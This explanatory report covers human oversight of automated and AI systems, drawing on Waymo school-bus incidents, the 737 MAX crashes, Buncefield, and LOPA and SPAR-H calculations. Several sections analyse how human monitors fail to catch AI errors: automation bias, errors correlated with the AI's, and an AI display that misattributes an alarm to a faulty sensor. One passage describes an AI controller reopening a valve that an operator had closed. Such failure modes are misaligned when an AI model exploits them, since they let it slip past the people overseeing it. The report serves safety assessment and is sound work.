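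This was the escalation arrangement, in which an AI refers doubtful cases to a person. Waymo's remote staff answered too slowly during the San Francisco power failure. In Austin, the car had correctly stopped, but the person's wrong answer let it proceed. The arrangement relies on a person resolving the car's uncertainty more reliably than the car can, and someone far away who has to answer a single question about a scene may not be able to do so.

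School Bus Fleet reported that the weather was clear and the road dry, so bad conditions do not explain the mistake. Six vehicles passed the stopped bus in total, which suggests that drivers at the scene also misread or ignored the signals. The NTSB has not determined why the agent answered "No". In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, so it may not appear until 2027 or 2028. Until then, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the fault lay in the picture, the wording, the agent's training or the time allowed.

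An assessor can still question the rule that combined the two judgements. If the rule had been to stop whenever either judgement was to stop, the car would have stayed where it was until the signals ended or someone confirmed that the bus was leaving. Waymo's cars would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind parked buses and might block traffic more often, which has its own risks, but a wrong answer from one agent could not have sent the car past children boarding a bus.

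The Austin incident was part of a longer series. NHTSA had opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, after an incident in Atlanta in September 2025. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its vehicles that December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the software update had worked. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). These totals are weak evidence about remote agents, because the cars may have passed many of the buses without consulting one.

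### The 737 MAX: four seconds to respond

The automation involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Buncefield fire followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. These accidents still help in assessing AI oversight because the designers relied on people in a similar way, and a person facing a confusing failure has much the same problem whether engineers wrote the rules or a computer learned them. The fixed rules also helped investigators establish exactly what the automation did, which can be much harder with a learned system.

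Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. An automatic function called MCAS responded by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

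Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and begin to counter it within about four seconds. They could use the trim switches on the control column and, if the movement continued, cut power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. The NTSB pointed out in its September 2019 safety recommendations that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses had reproduced the movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it in service.

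The omission mattered because a faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and made the captain's speed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's. The pilots therefore had to diagnose several apparent problems at once. MCAS stopped when a pilot used the trim switches and started again five seconds later, so it did not look like the continuous runaway that crews had trained for. Before the Lion Air crash, Boeing's manuals for pilots did not explain MCAS.

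Some evidence against the four-second assumption existed years before the crashes. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee. Johnsen and Park observe that people can take ten minutes to understand a crisis and act correctly. That figure comes from a different kind of work and would be far too pessimistic for a trained reflex, but a pilot facing several conflicting alarms is no longer relying on a trained reflex.

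The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from bulletins that followed the first crash, and they cut power to the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to restore its balance with the manual wheel. They appear from the flight data to have turned the power back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's handling contributed to the crash, because the crew had left the engines at take-off thrust. Either way, the correct first step was not enough, so an assessor should check that every step of a recovery procedure is still physically possible by the time the person reaches it.

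### Buncefield: the alarm that shared a gauge

The Buncefield accident closely resembles the one at the invented terminal. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at a depot north of London. At about 3:05 the next morning, the tank's level gauge stuck. The reading stayed flat while petrol kept flowing in, and the tank began to overflow at about 5:37. The vapour exploded shortly after 6:00. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, largely because it happened early on a Sunday.

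Supervisors in the depot's control room were supposed to stop the flow when the gauge or its alarms showed that the tank was nearly full. If the supervisors did not, a separate high-level switch was supposed to shut off the supply automatically.

The official investigation found that the supervisors' alarms took their readings from the gauge that had stuck, so they stayed silent as the tank filled. The calculations for the invented terminal assumed that "the alarm always sounds", which was false at Buncefield. The supervisors had about two and a half hours to notice the flat reading, so Buncefield would easily have passed a desk check based on a time budget. But their screen could show only one tank fully at a time, and in practice they relied on the alarms to know when to act.

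The backup switch failed for a different reason. A padlock had to hold its test lever in the working position, but the people who installed and operated the switch did not understand what the padlock was for, and nobody had fitted one. The switch therefore did not work, although the drawings showed it as a working safeguard.

The gauge had also stuck 14 times in the three and a half months before the fire. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and did not always log the fault. An assessor might have learned more by asking them how often the gauge stuck than by reading the maintenance records.

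### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which responsibility falls on a person who had only limited control over an automated system. In her 2019 paper of that name, she points out that a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest operator. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on how the control room had misled them.

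The legal aftermath in Tempe seems to fit. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Nobody faced charges for disabling the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, removing the second operator or leaving the cabin video unwatched.

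But the operator had more control than Elish's description suggests. The steering wheel and brake worked, and nothing blocked her view. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been paying attention. She was also breaking a rule she had been taught. Even a "just culture", the principle in European aviation law that protects staff who make honest mistakes, might not have protected her. The exceptions that Johnsen and Park quote include gross negligence and wilful violations.

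Elish's idea therefore explains who was punished in Tempe better than it explains the operator's conduct. The operator controlled what happened in the last few seconds, but Uber's decisions over the previous months had determined how likely her attention was to lapse and whether anything else would stop the car if it did. The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision and handling of complacency as contributing factors.

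Operators can also blame the automation. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, in 2026 and killed a woman inside, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon reports that federal investigators found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. When a company's safeguards fail, courts can punish companies rather than operators. After Buncefield, a British court fined five companies, including the manufacturer of the switch.

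A company that replaces a guilty operator with a more careful one still has the same design, but the operator's guilt can make the case seem closed to an assessor. Punishment can also make other operators less willing to report their own lapses, which are some of the best evidence a company can get about how its oversight works.

### The rescues that nobody records

The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew, with a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, had the same failure on the same aircraft. They cut power to the stabiliser motor and continued safely to Jakarta. The Indonesian investigators found that the maintenance log did not mention the stall warning or the procedure the crew had used, so neither the engineers nor the next crew knew how serious the fault had been.

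Because the human check worked that evening, the faulty system stayed in service. Something similar happened at Buncefield each time supervisors freed the stuck gauge without logging it. Accident records leave out most successful interventions, so they make people look less reliable than they are. They can also make a system look safer than it is, because a person may have been quietly compensating for its faults.

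Even crashes can go unrecorded. NHTSA found that Tesla received data mainly for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police report in the United States. The Waymo incident in Austin involved no collision, and it became known in a city where the school district was reporting such violations.

These accidents cannot be used to estimate the terminal operator's *p*, because the accident reports do not give the number of demands. Ten failures to intervene might come from 20 demands or from 20,000. To count the demands, a company has to record each occasion when an operator stops a transfer, overrides the AI or frees a stuck instrument, including those that end well.

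Accident reports are better at showing which assumptions to check. Hindsight makes the weaknesses look more obvious than they were, but someone could have done each of the following checks beforehand with equipment or records that already existed.

| Accident | Assumption that failed | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | One operator will keep watching and see a hazard that the software has missed | Review a random sample of cabin video, and compare the timing of the software's alert with the time a driver needs |
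| Tesla Autopilot crashes | A driver who satisfies the attention check is watching the road | Record where drivers look while they satisfy it |
| Austin, 2026 | A remote agent's answer is more reliable than the car's decision to stop | Give agents recorded scenes with known answers, and measure how often they wrongly release the car |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Pilots will recognise the failure and respond within about four seconds | Simulate the sensor failure with all its warnings, using airline pilots who do not expect it |
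| Buncefield, 2005 | An alarm or the backup switch will act if the gauge fails | Trace every alarm to its sensor, and test the switch in the position in which staff normally leave it |

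## Deciding how much risk reduction to credit to an operator

A plant owner deciding whether a tank needs another safeguard has to estimate *p*, even though accident reports do not give a failure rate for operators. By convention, the process industries treat the operator as one of several safeguards, assign the operator a probability of failure on demand, and multiply it by the probabilities for the other safeguards. The hard part is deciding when the probability assigned to the operator is justified.

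### Multiplying the safeguards

The usual method is layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, which chemical companies and an industry safety centre developed in the 1990s. The analyst picks one accident, estimates how often something starts it, and multiplies by the failure probability of each safeguard that could stop it:

accident frequency = initiating frequency × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) sets out three rules that a safeguard must meet to count. It must be independent of the initiating event and of the other safeguards. It must be able to stop the accident by itself, which for an operator means detecting the problem, working out what to do and doing it. The company must have records that an outsider can check.

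Many British sites start with the operator failure rate given by the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE). HSE typically assumes that in a well-designed system an operator fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. At best, HSE says, a company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps reviewing them, may achieve one in a hundred. At the invented terminal, where the AI fails once in ten years, the one-in-ten rate gives one overflow in 100 years.

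HSE also does not let a supplier claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about one failure in 11 years, for a control system such as the AI that was not designed as a safety system. The terminal's AI is already close to that limit. If its supplier advertised one failure in 50 years, an analyst following this rule would not use the figure.

The failure probability of 0.1 usually assigned to an operator is more a convention than a measurement. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies that fuel sites had sent to HSE after Buncefield. The studies usually took the 0.1 from a standard and gave no evidence from the site. Nine of the 15 gave at least one safeguard a failure probability of exactly 0.19, which is the result if the alarm equipment and the operator each fail one time in ten. One site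 had assumed 0.3 for the response to an alarm, which the reviewers thought reasonable provided the operator had nothing else to do at the time. A higher value might be appropriate for an operator who is also booking in road tankers.

### What a claim better than 0.1 requires

Claiming a lower failure probability for the operator is tempting because it seems to cost little. If the terminal's owner claimed 0.01 instead of 0.1, the calculated interval between overflows would rise from 100 years to 1,000 without any new equipment.

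HSE does not accept good training alone as grounds for claiming a failure probability below 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. Below that figure, the alarm and the operator together become a safety-related system and need a safety integrity level (SIL). Each SIL is a band of reliability with its own requirements for design and testing. SIL 1 covers failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, and SIL 2 covers those from 0.01 down to 0.001. HSE passes on industry guidance that such alarms should be separate from the process control system, look different from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay on view while active. The operator needs a simple written response that never varies, and the company must state and verify the workload and performance it claims.

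*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* adds that a specialist should estimate the chance of human error separately for observing, diagnosing, planning and acting. It also rules out SIL 2 for any function that includes an operator's response, whereas HSE's general guidance allows SIL 1 or SIL 2. *Evaluating Human Response to an Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that helps safety teams decide within about 15 minutes whether a single credit of 0.1 is justified. The tool does not cover a second credit.

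The claimed figure also has to cover the whole chain of sensor, alarm, operator and valve. If the sensor and valve together fail once in 100 demands, even a perfect operator cannot bring the chain's probability of failure below 0.01.

### When the alarm earns no credit

The example so far assumes that the terminal's alarm works whenever the AI fails. If the alarm software instead relies on the AI's estimate of the tank level, the alarm stays silent when the AI estimates that a nearly full tank is half full, as the Buncefield alarm did when the gauge stuck. The fuel storage guidance does not allow credit for an alarm that depends on the component whose failure started the event. The operator's *p* is therefore 1 again, and the tank overflows once in ten years, however well the company has trained its staff.

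The AI can also fail in other ways, for instance by estimating the level correctly and then sending the wrong command to the valve. Under the guidance, the analyst can account for this by splitting the initiating event into its separate causes. If half the AI's failures come from a bad level estimate and half from a bad command, the operator fails on all of the first half and one in ten of the second. The operator's average probability of failure is then 0.55, which gives an overflow about every 18 years. The owner would need evidence for the half-and-half split, which may be hard to find for a learned controller.

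A fault in equipment further along the chain, such as an inlet valve stuck open, can also remove the credit. If the alarm runs on the same control computer as the AI, the guidance is that both functions can receive credit only if they have separate sensors and valves, and usually separate input cards. Some companies never credit both in this case. Chambers reports that HSE would also reject a claim if other work competes for the operator's time.

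The rule also applies to people. If an operator's mistake starts the event, the simplest approach is to assume that the same operator will not respond correctly to the alarm that follows. This affects any site where the operator approves the AI's plans. An operator who approved a transfer into a tank without enough room has already misjudged the situation, and that misjudgment may affect how they interpret the alarm.

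These rules cover wires, valves and people, but an AI can defeat their purpose without breaking any of them. Suppose the terminal installs a separate gauge, a separately wired alarm and a second valve, so that the alarm is independent on paper. When it sounds, the AI's display still gives a faulty sensor as the cause and recommends a reset. The operator has an independent warning but an explanation from the system that has just failed. The human check then adds little, as when an engineer checks a calculation using only the AI's own inputs. An assessor should therefore ask where the operator's explanation comes from as well as where the alarm gets its signal.

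### Comparing the operator with an automatic trip

An automatic trip closes a valve without operator action when a separate sensor detects a high level. Engineers can estimate its reliability from how often it breaks and how often someone tests it. If a trip develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 a year and someone tests it once a year, a fault will last half a year on average before a test finds it. The trip's average probability of failure on demand is therefore 0.02 × ½ = 0.01.

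| Safeguards at the terminal | Calculation | One overflow in |
|---|---|---|
| Operator whose alarm depends on the AI's level estimate | 0.1 × 1 | 10 years |
| Operator with an independent alarm | 0.1 × 0.1 | 100 years |
| Independent trip, no credit for the operator | 0.1 × 0.01 | 1,000 years |
| Independent trip and credited operator | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 10,000 years |

The trip alone gets credit for ten times the risk reduction of the typical operator, but only if it meets BS EN 61511, the safety standard for such systems. Otherwise, the fuel storage guidance allows it a probability of failure on demand no lower than 0.1, the same as the operator's.

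The last row also assumes that the trip and the operator fail independently. Suppose both close the same valve, and that it sticks once in 200 demands, which accounts for half of the trip's failures. A stuck valve then defeats both safeguards. Their combined failure probability is about 0.0055 instead of 0.001, and the tank overflows about once in 1,800 years. The operator still helps, but less than doubles the average time between overflows that the trip achieves alone.

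Even one overflow in 10,000 years may be too many. In a worked example for an invented petrol tank, Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, sets a target of one Buncefield-type explosion in ten million years, because such an explosion could harm people outside the site. He assumes that the weather is calm enough for a large vapour cloud 3 per cent of the time and that the cloud then ignites with a probability of 0.8. One overflow in 10,000 years would then mean one explosion in about 417,000 years, which is 24 times as often as the target allows. Chambers warns against using his figures for real sites, but the example shows why an owner may need more protection than a good operator and a good trip provide.

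Chambers's example also counts causes that the terminal's calculation leaves out. At 50 deliveries a year, someone who lines up the wrong tank once in 200 attempts causes 0.25 potential overflows a year, more than the AI causes. Chambers credits the operator's alarm against this error, because the gauge is still working, but gives the alarm no credit when the gauge or the inlet valve has failed. Each of his five causes alone requires at most a SIL 1 system, but together they require SIL 2. An owner who analyses only the AI's failures could therefore buy a safeguard that is too weak.

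A second person can also receive credit. Chambers assigns 0.1 to a field operator who checks the level at set intervals with a separate instrument and can stop the flow. The fuel storage guidance gives no credit for casual checks and warns that the first operator may take less care if someone else is going to check.

### Estimating a figure for one task

A company can use human reliability analysis, a family of methods, to estimate how likely its own operator is to fail at a defined task under stated conditions. One of the simpler methods is SPAR-H, which analysts use for US nuclear plants. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains how to apply it.

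The analyst first divides the task into diagnosis and action. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, including the simple decision to act, and has a base failure probability of 0.01. Action covers simple physical steps, such as pressing a button, and has a base probability of 0.001. Whaley and colleagues warn against leaving out diagnosis, since people rarely act without it.

The analyst then rates eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier in the method's worksheets. A factor's multiplier stays at 1 unless there is evidence that the factor affects this task, and the analyst should not count the same problem under two factors.

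At the terminal, the operator needs 11 of the 15 minutes, which is a normal rating for time. With several alarms sounding, he needs 16, and SPAR-H then treats failure as certain. Stress is rated high because the alarm could mean a fire, and the diagnosis is rated moderately complex because the operator must decide whether the rise is real or the sensor is faulty. The table compares a display that shows the readings correctly with one on which the AI wrongly attributes the rise to a faulty sensor.

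| Diagnosis | Correct display | Wrong AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Moderate complexity | × 2 | × 2 |
| Display | × 1 | × 50 (misleading) |
| Other five factors | × 1 | × 1 |
| Result | 0.04 | 0.67 |

Simple multiplication in the last column would give 2, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H corrects for this with

probability = (*b* × *F*) ÷ (*b* × (*F* − 1) + 1),

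where *b* is the base probability and *F* is the product of the multipliers, here 200. The answer is 2 ÷ 2.99, or 0.67. Closing the valve adds 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 in both cases, so the operator fails about once in 24 demands with a correct display and on two demands in three with a misleading one.

Even with the better figure, 0.042, the owner cannot claim more than the conventional credit, because the limit of 0.1 still applies to an alarm that does not meet the safety standard. The worse figure raises the operator's average failure probability above 0.1 if the AI wrongly identifies the sensor as faulty in more than about one in eleven of its failures, and the conventional credit is then too generous.

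SPAR-H then adjusts for dependence between one failure and the next. Suppose the operator can ask a supervisor to have the pump stopped, and the supervisor working alone would also fail with a probability of 0.042. If their failures were independent, both would fail about once in 570 demands. But if the operator says that the sensor is faulty, the supervisor starts from the same mistake. For high dependence, SPAR-H raises the supervisor's failure probability to (1 + 0.042) ÷ 2, or 0.52. Both then fail about once in 46 demands, so adding the supervisor roughly halves the risk instead of dividing it by 24.

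Whaley and colleagues trace this kind of dependence to a wrong understanding of the situation that persists from one task to the next. New information can correct that understanding. A supervisor who can see the second gauge on their own screen has a chance to reject the operator's explanation, unlike one who only hears the operator over the radio.

### How far to trust the estimate

The method gives precise figures, but they depend on rough judgements that another analyst might make differently, such as rating the stress as normal or treating an AI message as part of the procedure instead of the display. In 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues published a test of three older methods in which 30 British assessors estimated the probabilities of errors whose true rates the researchers knew. About 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the terminal's estimate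 of 0.042, a factor of ten either way gives a range from one overflow in 24 years to one in 2,400.

The International HRA Empirical Study compared analysts' predictions with the performance of 14 nuclear crews in a research simulator at Halden in Norway. The teams of analysts used different methods, and their estimates for the same task often differed by more than a factor of ten. In a later American study, several teams used the same method and their estimates still differed, partly because the teams had understood the task differently.

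One of the Halden tasks resembles the terminal's problem. A relief valve was leaking, and each crew had five minutes to order another valve closed to isolate it. The indicator wrongly showed the leaking valve as closed to seven crews, who all failed, and showed it as open to the other seven, who all succeeded. The groups were small and the time limit was short, but the result supports giving a misleading display a much larger multiplier than stress or complexity.

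The NRC developed a newer family of methods, called IDHEAS, partly to reduce the differences between analysts. One version divides a task into detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams, and the analyst must specify which would fail. This makes disagreements easier to find, though a panel of experts estimated the error probabilities for an earlier version. The NRC has since paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how the method adjusts error probabilities for working conditions. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limitations.

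Estimates for fuel sites also vary widely. The safeguards in the 15 studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed had combined failure probabilities ranging from 0.001 to 0.19. Some of that range reflects real differences between sites, but only one study had tested how far its conclusion depended on its assumptions. At the terminal, such a test would show that the decision to install a trip is sound whether the operator's *p* is 0.04 or 0.4, because the trip is much less likely to fail than the operator at either value. A decision not to install the trip would depend on the operator's actual *p*, which is unknown.

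### The missing data on AI advice

Human reliability methods come mainly from nuclear control rooms, where the typical problem is a failed instrument or a confusing panel. SPAR-H's rating for a misleading display, which covers faulty instruments, is the method's closest match to an AI that gives a wrong diagnosis. Unlike a faulty instrument, however, an AI can give a plausible cause and recommend a response. Analysts have no large dataset on how often trained operators accept such advice when it is wrong.

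None of the eight factors measures how reliable the automation has been, either. Nine years of correct answers from an AI would not change any of the ratings, although the experiments on complacency suggest that people check less when automation has a steady record. The terminal's estimate of 0.67 is close to the share of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed, but only by coincidence, because a different rating for stress or complexity would have changed the estimate.

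Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, tries to calculate the risk from people and automation together. His example is a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could explode if the pressure gets too high. A simple LOPA with four safeguards (the control system, an operator who responds to alarms, an automatic safety system and a manual shutdown) gives an accident probability of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million.

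Wen then builds a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The network includes technical causes, such as sensor and power failures, and 15 influences on the operator, such as fatigue and time pressure. It gives an accident probability of 7.6 in a million with the most favourable inputs and about 110 in a million with the least favourable, which are 76 and 1,100 times the LOPA figure.

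Wen changed both the input probabilities and the way of combining them, and had no accident record to compare with either result, so the gap does not show that LOPA underestimates the risk by those factors. Some inputs are expert judgements, and he recommends using such imprecise ranges only for comparisons. The LOPA version also includes two credits for human action in one sequence, one for the alarm response and one for the manual shutdown. Under the fuel storage guidance, crediting both would be questionable if the same operator did them.

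Wen uses "AI" to include conventional controllers, alarms and trips, but he leaves out controllers based on machine learning because industry was still trying them out. This is a more basic limitation for an assessor of AI. The model can represent an operator who is tired when a sensor fails, but not one who abandons a correct diagnosis because of a learned system's output.

A companion paper, *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023), comes closer to that problem. It argues that a person and an AI can disagree about what they observe, how to interpret it or what to do, even when neither has broken down in the usual sense. At the terminal, the operator might close the inlet valve and the AI might reopen it based on an estimate that the tank is half empty. LOPA has no term for this because it assumes that a safeguard stays in place once it has worked. The designer can remove the conflict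 by making the operator's command lock the valve until someone resets it.

A company could also use data on how its own operators behave. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) examines whether such data can help predict correct responses to alarms. To estimate *p* from such data, the terminal's owner would still need cases where the AI's diagnosis was wrong, and would have to create them in a trial because there are so few real failures.

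## Calculating what a person and an AI achieve together

How well an operator and an AI perform together depends on the error rates of both. The pair can do better than either alone or worse than both. A few short formulas show which to expect. They use only a handful of rates, but a company has to measure those on its own people and AI.

### Reviewing the AI's answers

Suppose the AI in the engineering office drafts 10,000 relief-valve calculations a year and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer checks every one, misses 40 per cent of the AI's errors, and wrongly changes 0.5 per cent of the correct calculations. The reviewer therefore fixes 60 of the 100 wrong calculations, leaves 40, and introduces errors into about 50 of the 9,900 correct ones. The office issues about 90 wrong calculations, compared with 100 without the review.

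Write *e* for the AI's error rate, *m* for the share of its errors that the reviewer misses, and *w* for the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Then

final error rate = *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *w* = 0.004 + 0.00495 = 0.895%.

The reviewer catches most of the errors and still cuts the total by only a tenth, because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 99 to one. Review reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer fixes more than he introduces:

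*e* × (1 − *m*) > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

With these figures, *w* must stay below 0.61 per cent, or about one correct calculation in 165. This condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because the person has fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil.

| AI's error rate | Error rate after the same review | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.48% | Halves the errors |
| 1% | 0.90% | Removes a tenth of them |
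| 0.5% | 0.70% | Adds 40% |
| 0.1% | 0.54% | Multiplies them by more than five |

An office that buys a better AI and keeps the same review could therefore issue worse calculations than the AI would alone. The table holds the reviewer's behaviour fixed, which is unrealistic. With a more reliable AI, the reviewer would probably override less, which lowers *w*, and check less, which raises *m*.

The formula counts every error equally and assumes that every fix is right. At the terminal, a missed error is worse than a needless stop. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a wrong override, the left side of the condition is multiplied by ten, and review is worthwhile even for the AI that errs in 0.1 per cent of cases. The owner has to choose this factor before anyone can judge whether review is useful.

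### Judging separately, then combining

In a parallel arrangement, the person and the AI judge each case separately. Suppose an operator and an AI both assess whether planned transfers are safe. The operator misses 20 per cent of the unsafe transfers and objects to 5 per cent of the safe ones. The AI misses 30 per cent and objects to 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, their combined error rates can be calculated by multiplication.

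If either the person or the AI can stop the transfer, an unsafe one goes ahead only when both miss the danger, which happens in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent of cases. A safe one goes ahead only when neither objects, so the site needlessly stops 1 − (0.95 × 0.9) = 14.5 per cent of safe transfers. If both must object to stop a transfer, 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 44 per cent of unsafe transfers go ahead, and the site needlessly stops 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 per cent of safe ones.

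| Rule | Unsafe transfers missed | Safe transfers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 20% | 5% |
| AI alone | 30% | 10% |
| Stop if either objects | 6% | 14.5% |
| Stop only if both object | 44% | 0.5% |

If ten in every 1,000 transfers are unsafe, letting either party stop a transfer catches 1.4 more unsafe transfers than the operator alone would, but causes 94 more needless stops, or about 67 for each extra catch. Avoiding a fire may justify that many needless stops, but someone has to deal with them every week.

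Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this choice. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, point out that requiring both to object may be more accurate when the condition is rare, because it avoids false alarms. In the example, that rule makes about nine errors in 1,000 transfers, while the more cautious rule makes 144. But four of the nine are unsafe transfers that went ahead, compared with fewer than one under the cautious rule.

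### When both miss the same hazard

The 6 per cent depends on independence. If *r* is the correlation between the operator's misses and the AI's, the share of unsafe transfers that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) = 0.06 + 0.183*r*.

At *r* = 0.3 this gives a joint miss rate of about 11.5 per cent, nearly twice the figure for independent errors. The operator then misses 38 per cent of the unsafe transfers that the AI misses, compared with 20 per cent of unsafe transfers overall. At *r* = 0.76, the highest value these miss rates allow, the joint miss rate reaches 20 per cent and the AI catches none of the unsafe transfers that the operator misses.

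A person and an AI can make correlated errors even if they never communicate. Ghanem (2026) explains why in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, using a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software. Cases vary in difficulty, and if some are hard for everyone, the chance that both the person and the AI fail is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how much the difficulty of cases for one rises and falls with their difficulty for the other.

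For example, suppose half the unsafe transfers are easy to spot, and the operator and the AI each miss 5 per cent of those. Of the hard half, the operator misses 35 per cent and the AI misses 55 per cent. Their average miss rates are still 20 and 30 per cent, but they both miss the same transfer in 0.25 per cent of easy cases and 19.25 per cent of hard ones, or 9.75 per cent overall. Knight and Leveson found the same pattern when they tested 27 independently written programs, which failed together far more often than independence would predict.

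The covariance can also be negative. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a later model in which designers force teams to use different methods, so that a case that is hard for one may be easy for the other. At the terminal, the AI could use the level gauge while the operator calculates the expected level from the pumping rate and elapsed time. A stuck gauge would then give the AI a wrong level but would not affect the operator's estimate.

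Ghanem proposes measuring dependence by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independence predicts. In the terminal example with *r* = 0.3, the ratio is 11.5 ÷ 6, or about 1.9. The ratio applies only to a particular pair of operator and AI, so an operator may be a nearly independent check on one AI and a poor check on another. An operator who reads the AI's verdict before forming a view loses independence from it. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002) studied the same problem in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, for a person who reads X-ray films for cancer with a computer's help.

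Recent measurements make 0.3 a more sensible starting assumption for *r* than zero. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a statement was deceptive. The errors of people working unaided had a correlation of 0.41 with those of an AI model, and the errors of two AI models had a correlation of 0.60 with each other. In seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the published counts give correlations from about 0.01 to 0.37. These figures pool missed problems with false alarms, and none comes from a plant.

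Shi and colleagues also found that people's errors overlapped more with the AI's when they had its help. On questions that one model got wrong, groups of three unaided people answered correctly 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20.6 per cent for groups that chose from the model's three suggested answers. Accuracy across all questions was almost the same, at 62.5 per cent without help and 61.7 per cent with it, so a company that tracked only the average would not notice that its reviewers had become a much weaker check on the model. The researchers did not treat the comparison as proof that the assistance caused the drop, but it is consistent with the experiments on automation bias.

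### The case for an imperfect AI

The same arithmetic supports an argument for using AI systems that are not very good. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) responds to LabSafety Bench, a test of how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. The LabSafety Bench paper concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none passed 70 per cent accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour objects that nobody has to use such a model alone. Laboratories already depend on people who get tired, overlook things while concentrating on something else, and grow used to shortcuts. If an AI checks the same work, a hazard gets through only when both miss it.

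Radpour works out three cases by multiplying the miss rates. The last column below repeats the calculation with a correlation of 0.3.

| Person and AI | Person alone misses | Both miss, independent | Both miss, *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert person (80% found), weak AI (60%) | 20% | 8% | 14% |
| Alert person (80%), average AI (70%) | 20% | 6% | 11.5% |
| Tired person (50%), average AI (70%) | 50% | 15% | 22% |

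The argument still holds if the person's and the AI's misses are moderately correlated. Even the weak AI catches about three in ten of the alert person's misses, and the tired person benefits most. Radpour is right that a score below 70 per cent does not show that a model is useless as a second check.

The more doubtful assumption is that the person stays as careful once the AI is there. If their errors are independent, a person who misses 20 per cent of hazards when alert could miss up to 67 per cent before the average AI stopped being a net benefit. With *r* = 0.3, the limit is only 44 per cent. In Skitka's experiment, students missed about 3 per cent of events without an aid and about 40 per cent when they had an aid that stayed silent. Reliance on that scale would invalidate the calculation. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that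 people are more likely to reduce their effort when following a partner who performs well, while a poor partner can make them work harder. An AI that finds 60 per cent of hazards may therefore reduce the person's vigilance less than one that finds 95 per cent.

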